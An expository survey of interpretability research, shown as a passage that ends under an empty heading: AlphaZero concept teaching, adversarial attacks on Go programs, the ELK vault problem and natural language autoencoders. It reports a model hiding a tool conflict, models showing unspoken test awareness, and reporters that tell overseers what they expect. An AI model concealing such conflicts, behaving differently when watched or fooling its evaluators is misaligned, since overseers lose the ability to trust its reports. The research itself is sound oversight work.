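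Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 5, 2 and 7 after the chosen move and 3, 2 and 9 after a worse one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 pass, with scores of 5 and 3, but so do weights of 0, 0 and −1, with scores of −7 and −9. Each further comparison rules out some weights, so the researchers compared several steps and included worse lines that branched off later. They also favoured *sparse* weights, meaning that most were zero, so that each concept would depend on as few activations as possible. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they looked for weights that gave the chosen line a lower score.

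The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so it would score about 61% against the other. Both versions came from late in training, so a concept that explains their disagreement is unlikely to be basic.

### From 1,000 candidates to about 17

Many of the directions found this way were useless for teaching, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only a single position. The researchers therefore checked whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others.

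A student might improve simply because a stronger player was teaching it. To check, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The next filter selected for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main patterns in the activations from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept by combining patterns from one set or the other. A set may lack the patterns a concept needs, just as a painter with only red and yellow can make orange but not green. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's patterns consistently reproduced it better than the grandmasters' patterns did. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

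If there had been 1,000 candidate concepts, the teachability filter would have removed 976 and left 24. The novelty filter would then have removed six or seven, leaving 17 or 18.

People may already know a concept that passes the novelty filter. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it, and the comparison uses only AlphaZero's internal representations of their games.

More seriously, AlphaZero may use some concepts that the student could not learn from examples, and the teachability filter would remove these along with the coincidences and the familiar ideas. The 97.6% figure does not show how many such concepts the filter removed. The filter is fine for researchers who want something to teach, but it would be a poor way to find everything that influences a program's choices. The student also shares AlphaZero's design, so it might learn concepts that people can't.

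Researchers in other fields use similar cut-offs. *Glyph* (2026), which looks for concepts in a model of clinical data, counts a concept as interpretable only if its description scores at least 75% accuracy on a test. When radiologists looked at the images picked out by one concept, they saw patients with severely swollen, fluid-filled bowels. A concept below the cut-off might be noise or something real that nobody has managed to describe.

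### Four world champions and 103 puzzles

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, then tried a new set on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for studying the answers.

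In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

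| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be seven out of 16. Either way, he solved one more puzzle than before.

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. If all the puzzles were equally hard, luck would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so with eight gains, three ties and two losses, the usual formula gives at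 least 0.3. The improvement is still probably real, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

The researchers used different puzzles before and after the lesson, so nobody could succeed by remembering an answer. They split the puzzles at random, which made the second set as likely to be harder as easier. The grandmasters may still have improved because they got used to the task, or because they noticed that AlphaZero's answer was often a quiet, odd-looking move and started looking for odd moves everywhere.

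Schut and colleagues mention this second possibility but argue that it should matter less for top players, who routinely search for unusual ideas. That is reasonable, but one of these players solved none of his first 12 puzzles, so he could have gained a lot from knowing what kind of answer to look for. The answers also came in a mixed batch without labels, which makes it easier to learn AlphaZero's general style than three separate concepts.

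A comparison group could have helped separate these explanations. The researchers had one for the student networks, some of which trained on random positions, but not for the grandmasters. World champions are scarce, but the researchers could have tested each grandmaster on six concepts and taught only three. If scores had risen equally on all six, the grandmasters would have learned something more general than the concepts.

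*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes another test, in which people predict whether a machine's concept is present in a new chess position. A grandmaster who had learned only to look for strange moves would have trouble, because positions without the concept can also call for strange moves.

Other teaching experiments have used comparison groups. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes one on forks and pins, two standard chess tactics. Some learners received useful explanations of the recommended moves, some received placebos that looked like explanations but weren't useful, and some received none. However, all the explanations came from people, and the tactics were not new.

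*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) provides better evidence that people can learn something useful from machines and pass it on, at least in the task it tested. Each generation of players in a chain learned from the previous one, and some chains started with machine players. People in those chains earned more than people in all-human chains, by an estimated advantage of about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and 229 in the fourth, though both figures are uncertain.

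The grandmaster study is weaker evidence, and Schut and colleagues call it preliminary. The champions got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and learning some of its concepts is a plausible reason. But the study didn't prove that they had acquired 13 new concepts, or even the eight on which they improved.

### When AlphaZero writes the answer key

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, they marked a matching move wrong if the grandmaster's reasoning was wrong. This rules out some lucky guesses but requires someone to judge the reasoning. Outsiders can inspect the puzzles but not the individual answers, which the researchers kept private.

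Some grandmasters thought of AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it. One considered advancing a pawn to a4 and rejected it. The researchers list "overthinking" among the possible reasons for lower scores. Players who rejected the move had the idea but judged it differently from AlphaZero, so a lesson that only showed them the idea would not have helped. They still received no credit, just like players who never noticed the move.

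In another puzzle, a grandmaster called AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 wrong in practice. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero trained to play as well as possible, while people also take advantage of an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. The grandmaster's objection and AlphaZero's move could both have been sound, since a move that works only if White finds a long series of difficult replies may be excellent for a program but bad for a person.

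The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing better chess. A grandmaster who learned to copy one of AlphaZero's mistakes would gain a point. To test whether the lesson itself improved their play, a different engine could grade the moves, or the grandmasters could play out the positions against strong opponents.

Chess makes such a test unusually easy. The rules determine who has won, thousands of games give a precise measure of a player's strength, and centuries of play provide a good record of what people already know. Chess players often study lines of moves, so the grandmasters could learn from them without a translation. By contrast, a doctor who learned a new concept from a medical model might have to follow patients for years to find out whether the concept helped them.

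Even in chess, results measure the program as a whole. AlphaZero's victories are good evidence that it usually chooses strong moves, but they do not show that any particular move was best, and they are no evidence that the researchers correctly identified the concept behind that move.

### Putting a machine's concept into words

Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe the concept in the bishop puzzle. They described it as using an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but warned that this might not capture its full depth. They also linked it to the familiar concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, though a player could know all of this and still miss the bishop move.

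The study avoided the problem by teaching from examples, much as Kuhn said physics students learn "force" and "mass". But people who have no word for a concept will struggle to discuss it or check that they have learned the same thing. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, and two colleagues later argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people need new words for machine concepts. They say a good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to carry precise information.

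Examples alone are not always enough to teach people a concept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a computer program had learned. The paper argues that the strongest test of a machine's discovery is whether scientists who learn it can then solve problems they could not before.

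*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that language models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy it tested. More recent models also have trouble explaining chess. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked models why the engine Stockfish preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to name a feature that was present in the good positions that followed and absent from the bad ones. Press and Golubev then checked each explanation on new positions, including some where the player had started with the right move but gone wrong later.

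Many explanations failed this check. One, that Black had a pawn on d6, was true in the good examples and false in the bad ones, but it was still true after Black had thrown away the advantage. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly for explanations, and 29.6% when it first proposed general chess features, tested them on 200,000 positions and chose from the ones that worked.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the second 60% of the time. The uncertainty range was 49 to 71%, which includes 50%, so the preference could have been due to chance. The players only judged the explanations, and nobody tested whether reading them improved their chess.

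Professional Go players have been learning from programs for years without good explanations. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence increased sharply after DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated a top professional in 2016, bringing human games closer to those of engines. Players probably learned this from programs, but the rise began around 2008, before AlphaGo, and there is no comparison group of modern professionals who never trained with AI.

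### Weaknesses that winning concealed

A program can win nearly all its games and still have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is rated 2750 in standard chess, which is strong even for a grandmaster. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces along the back row, it plays closer to amateur level. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits in a chess network can override its ability to look ahead, so finding a skill inside a network does not guarantee that the network will use it to choose a move.

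Researchers found a more surprising weakness in a Go program. Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group of their opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but human amateurs could beat the attacker.

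The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo can rescue it. Letting KataGo search longer helped, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, but this doesn't guarantee that it has no such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite another team whose attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search, and in 65% when it used 800 search steps. These results don't show that the chess version of AlphaZero has a similar flaw.

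KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, which worked well against the original attacker. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker that won 56% of games against the improved KataGo, even when it used 65,536 search steps per move. They also ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the final defender, then won 81% of games against that defender at 512 search steps. Replacing KataGo's network with a different type did not fix the problem either.

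Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent these ring shapes properly, although human amateurs easily learn to recognise them. Schut and colleagues' method for studying AlphaZero could not reveal a gap like this, because it looks only for concepts that a program uses. Their scoring would not reveal it either. If researchers tested Go players on ring positions and used KataGo's moves as the correct answers, a player who saved the ring would be marked wrong.

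## Training a model to report what it knows

People often have to judge an AI system's work from indirect evidence, such as a video or a report. A capable system might make the evidence look good without achieving the result people wanted. If its internal activations reflect what really happened, one solution would be to train it to answer questions about them truthfully. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, explored this idea in 2021 with a thought experiment.

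### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a camera's current view and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system follows that plan. The system does this for many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

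Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might put up a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond in its usual place, so that the video still looks normal when a thief takes the diamond. More cameras would help, but a more capable system might find a plan that fakes the view from all of them.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to take the screen into account. So its activations should contain information about the screen, even though the video doesn't reveal it. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model represents but does not output, like this. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

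People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, such as thefts in full view of the camera. They then have to hope it also answers correctly when they can't tell what happened.

### Two reporters with the same training score

At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in training. A *direct translator* works out from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

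| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief visibly puts up a screen, then takes it | A screen going up, then the diamond | No | No |
| A thief puts up a screen too fast for the camera, then takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |
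| Nobody touches it, but the camera replays old footage of an empty vault | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

If the training cases all resemble the first three rows, the two reporters get identical scores, and more cases of the same kind will not distinguish them. The same is true of Quine's rival translations, but here, unlike in Quine's case, there is a fact about where the diamond is.

Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get ten wrong in a predictable way. The human simulator will match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training will favour the simulator.

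### Remedies and counterexamples

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then record what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred flaws that people could discover, the operator might exploit one that the viewers don't think of. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then get the answer wrong.

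Christiano and colleagues reply that training might instead produce a reporter that simulates an ideal viewer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels, but it would still fail if the AI system fooled the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

People could try to learn the missing facts with help from AI, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. But a system that can explain everything it has learned may need far more computing power to train than one that only makes predictions. For example, a model might predict how a protein folds even though no one can say why it folds that way. Developers without enough computing power for the extra training would have only a predictor that used facts they did not know.

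Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters during training. The direct translator should usually be simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to look up the relevant facts, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose simulating a person takes 100 units of complexity for any predictor, while translation takes 10 units for a small predictor and 1,000 for a huge one. The penalty would select the translator for the small predictor but the simulator for the huge one, which is probably the predictor people most need to check.

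The Alignment Research Center then invited others to suggest solutions. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes the main ideas among 197 proposals. Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal about sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it is too fast for the camera. The direct translator answers "no" every time, but the human simulator switches to "yes" on the tenth. Training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations have hardly changed.

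This could fail if the predictor stores information in something like sentences. Inserting "not" adds only one word to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so a correct translator's answers would have to change sharply too.

All these counterexamples describe hypothetical predictors. The researchers reject a method if they can think of any plausible case where it fails, because they want one that will keep working as AI systems become more capable. A rejected method might still work well on real models. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists.

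### When the predictor has no concept of a diamond

Direct translation is easy if the predictor's ontology is close to ours. For instance, the predictor might record what is at each point in space. The direct translator could then check whether any point inside the vault contains diamond.

In an *ontology mismatch*, nothing in the predictor corresponds neatly to "diamond". If it represents only atoms, the translator needs a rule for recognising which arrangements of carbon atoms count as the diamond. A predictor's concepts can also be broader than ours, as when a system predicts social trends without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches where the predictor's distinctions are neither finer nor broader versions of human ones. They call the task of finding the correct match *ontology identification*.

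The answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" can be right or wrong even if the predictor has no concept of a diamond, because the question is about the vault. It is harder to say when the predictor "knows" the answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for a feature of its computation that reliably varies with whether the diamond is there and improves its predictions. This feature could be a complicated pattern across millions of activations. But if a fake would always look the same as the diamond on video, the predictor might have no such feature, and a reporter could only guess.

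"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets aside borderline questions, such as whether a diamond ground to dust is still in the vault. Alignment researchers have argued about whether an automatic method could avoid such questions if it learned only from a limited set of labelled cases.

Suppose a method guaranteed that its reporter would never wrongly answer "yes" and would correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people could not label. People could then add that case to the training set and run the method again. If they could always find a suitable predictor, repeating this might eventually cover every case, including very strange ones.

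A surgical robot might, for example, turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs would look healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To treat these cases differently, the method would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, and it is hard to see how factual labels alone could provide it. This suggests that no method can offer such a guarantee, but it is not a proof.

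Critics reply that the guarantee is unrealistically strong. If each round had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of a hundred rounds all being right would be only 37%. Repetition also adds no new information, so anything the method gets right in the hundredth round must already follow from the original labels and the method's assumptions.

A less ambitious approach would be to train the reporter to answer "unclear" in strange cases and have the AI system carry out only plans that get a clear "yes". This would keep the diamond safe but rule out some good plans. However, the reporter would have to recognise which cases are strange. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy without hesitation, and so would a reporter that had learned to imitate that person.

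### What correct feedback can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem of the two reporters a mathematical form. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect causes to effects and symbols mark an AI system's decisions and rewards. In one example, a system reads a weather station's measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the temperature, so the system may be able to infer whether the sun was out. But the station does not record sunshine, so the developers cannot check the answer, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

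In their terms, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove three main results:

- If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are always truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards honesty in the cases that people can check.
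- If the people giving feedback make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, any system that earns the highest possible reward in every situation is a simulator of those people.
- If people make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, unless something in the training favours honest systems over others that score equally well.

The paper's title overstates these results. Feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee honesty, but training might still produce an honest system. The proofs also do not rule out methods that examine the system's internals or favour direct translation in some other way.

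The proofs assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues therefore set ontology mismatch aside, though they ask what an honest answer would mean if a question matched nothing in the system's model of the world. Their results show that the human simulator would be a problem even without a mismatch, so learning a model's concepts would not be enough to make its answers trustworthy.

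### Concepts that people may lack

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a more extreme mismatch. They ask whether language models use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They call such distinctions *xeno-representations*, from the Greek for "foreign".

Locating a representation is different from saying what it means. Researchers have done both for refusal. They found a pattern of activations linked to a model declining a request, and the model refused much less often when they removed the pattern and more often when they added it. They could run the same experiments on a pattern they had no name for, by recording which inputs produce it, strengthening or suppressing it, and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

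Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that appears for a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a program's result. "Broken expectations" roughly describes these cases, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that also fits them all.

A candidate xeno-representation would have to appear reliably and affect the model's behaviour, and every attempt to describe it would have to fail. That last condition is hard to establish, because researchers may not have thought of the right description yet. All the paper's examples are hypothetical.

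The paper also discusses a real incident, though one that involves familiar concepts. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models were told they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let them reach real computer systems. One model kept writing in its reasoning that the situation was simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from that reasoning alone. People already understand the difference between a simulation and the real internet, so the difficulty was finding out how the model represented it.

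Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than possible descriptions. A yes-or-no distinction divides a network's internal states into two groups. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that the distinctions can't all be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. Finite descriptions can all be listed, ordered by length and then alphabetically, so some distinctions must have no description.

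Real networks have finitely many states, so people could in principle describe any distinction by listing the states on each side, but most of the lists would be impossibly long. Ten activations that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide those states, a number with 309 digits.

This shows only that many distinctions are possible, not that models use them. There are about 4.5 quadrillion ways to choose a group of cards from a pack of 52, and nearly all of these groups have no name. Card games use only a few of them, such as hearts and face cards. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit and say that only experiments can show which distinctions a model uses. Any distinction a trained network computes also has a finite description, which consists of the network's own settings and arithmetic. The question is whether people can turn that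 description into a concept they understand.

The paper's better argument is that many methods start with a human concept, such as sentiment or deception, and look for it inside the model. Finding the concept shows that the model represents it, but researchers learn little about what else the model represents.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

There are also reasons to expect a model's concepts to be mostly familiar. Language models learn from text people wrote, and developers then train them further using human instructions and ratings. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should produce a large overlap with human concepts. The world may also lead models to the same distinctions that people make, just as it led both the Tzeltal Maya and zoologists to recognise jaguars.

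In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. To test it, researchers can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption using the language model. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 40%. With 1,001 photographs, unrelated models would average 1%. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap rose as models became more capable.

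Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items instead of just the nearest ones. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that these scores can rise with a model's size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer models, 2,304 for two 48-layer models), and researchers often report only the best match.

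Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched, then recalculating the scores. After they corrected for chance, the upward trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but the items that were close neighbours in one model still overlapped substantially with those in other models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between models extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length. More capable models increasingly had the same links, but exact distances matched much less across models.

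Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that these links add much. About 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the result mostly repeated what was already known. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove an upward trend because of how it handles the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on the same overall arrangement.

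Shi and colleagues also examined a finding that the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours collapses in larger collections. They attribute this at least partly to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest items are the closest 1% of 1,000 photographs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. Two models might both group dogs together and still disagree about which ten of several thousand dogs look most like a particular beagle.

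Even strong convergence between models would not establish what their concepts are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating similarity between models as evidence of a single underlying reality, since some of the similarity may come from accidental patterns. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that people lack. The tests are poorly suited to finding such a distinction because they use photographs that people have already described in words.

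The evidence gives some reason to hope that models represent everyday things like diamonds in ways people can find. That would make a direct translator easier to build. It could also make a human simulator easier to build, because a model that has learned human concepts from human writing has also learned a lot about what people would say when they see a diamond on a screen.

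## Turning a language model's activations into text

The reporter in the vault example had to learn from cases where people already knew the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need such cases. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information about it.

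This is a *round-trip test*, which translates a message into another language and back, then compares the result with the original. The traveller with a nut allergy used one by asking a second Thai speaker to translate the warning card back into English. That speaker had no connection with the card's writer, but Anthropic's two models train together, and their reward depends on matching the activation rather than on whether the text describes it accurately.

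### Describing and rebuilding

A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in a slot where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads the passages and outputs a list of numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbaliser for passages that help the reconstructor do this. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it, and in this case the compressed form is English.

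The researchers score the match by the *fraction of variance explained*:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance of the original activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose each activation were a single number, and three of them were 2, 4 and 9. Their mean is 5, so the squared distances from it are 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 26. If the reconstructor guesses 4, 4 and 7, its squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The score is 1 − 8/26, or 0.69. Anthropic's systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

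The verbaliser can score well without writing readable English. In some early experiments, its text turned into gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore asked another Claude model to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses before the round-trip training began, and later penalised the verbaliser for writing in a very different style from the guesses.

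They also checked whether the two models had developed a secret code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on the exact wording.

### Findings with an independent check

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one such conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

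The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for clues to the user's "real" language. The evidence came from the training data, where the researchers later found such examples.

Another check used poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The descriptions mentioned rabbits at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited one description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, then shifted the model's real activation in the direction of the difference between the two results. In about half of attempts, the model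 rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit is an outcome test, and it shows that the description captured something that affects the rhyme, although half of the attempts failed. The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several words, or may matter more in a layer other than the one they were reading.

In a third case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces how features inside the model influence its answer supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that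 it had planned to deceive, but the tracing did not test that reading.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But descriptions of its activations included the idea that the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it.

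Because nobody can look up what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 descriptions from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if at least one mentioned a test.

- **Tests and ordinary use.** They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions as aware (two out of 50, both about designing tests). The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
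- **Pushing the activations.** Adding a pattern associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences could be noise.

The percentages themselves don't mean much, because a conversation counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had only a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also miss cases, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

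The philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an activation representing only that a prompt looks artificial would respond to all three changes in the same way as one representing that the model is being tested. A student can notice that a worksheet is laid out like an exam paper without thinking that it is an exam. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

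### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions also contain many *confabulations*, fluent and specific statements with no basis in what they describe. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description got the subject right but wrongly said that the text referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The researchers had another Claude model compare such claims with the original texts.

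| Kind of claim about the text | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Named person, place or other entity | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score rose, so a higher score does not show that the descriptions have become more accurate.

All of these claims are about the input text, so anyone can check them by reading it. The claims that matter most to safety researchers are about what the model believes or plans, and nobody has a comparable accuracy rate for those.

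Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby words. They found that recurring claims were more often true. But the same verbaliser produced every description, so repetition is not independent confirmation. Dean's astrologers also agreed with each other on some judgements that were no more accurate than a coin toss.

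### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers tested how much the system depends on the guesses it first learns from. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and changed only the guesses. In one experiment, they ended every guess with a demand to destroy Carthage, imitating the Roman senator Cato. The round-trip training removed this sentence within 100 steps, probably because the sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor.

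The researchers then asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers compared the system trained on these guesses with one trained on ordinary guesses. A Claude model judged how many claims in each system's descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text.

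| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Score before round-trip training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after round-trip training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, 99.3% of the claims from the system that started from false guesses were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary system. The ordinary system's claims became less accurate as its score improved.

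The experiment shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still get a good reconstruction score. The comparison with Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 supports this, since that system made far more true claims than either of the researchers' systems but scored only 0.61. The 99.3% is not an estimate of how often Anthropic's own systems are wrong, because the researchers used a smaller model and less data, and even their ordinary system was much less accurate than Anthropic's.

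### How a wrong description can identify an activation

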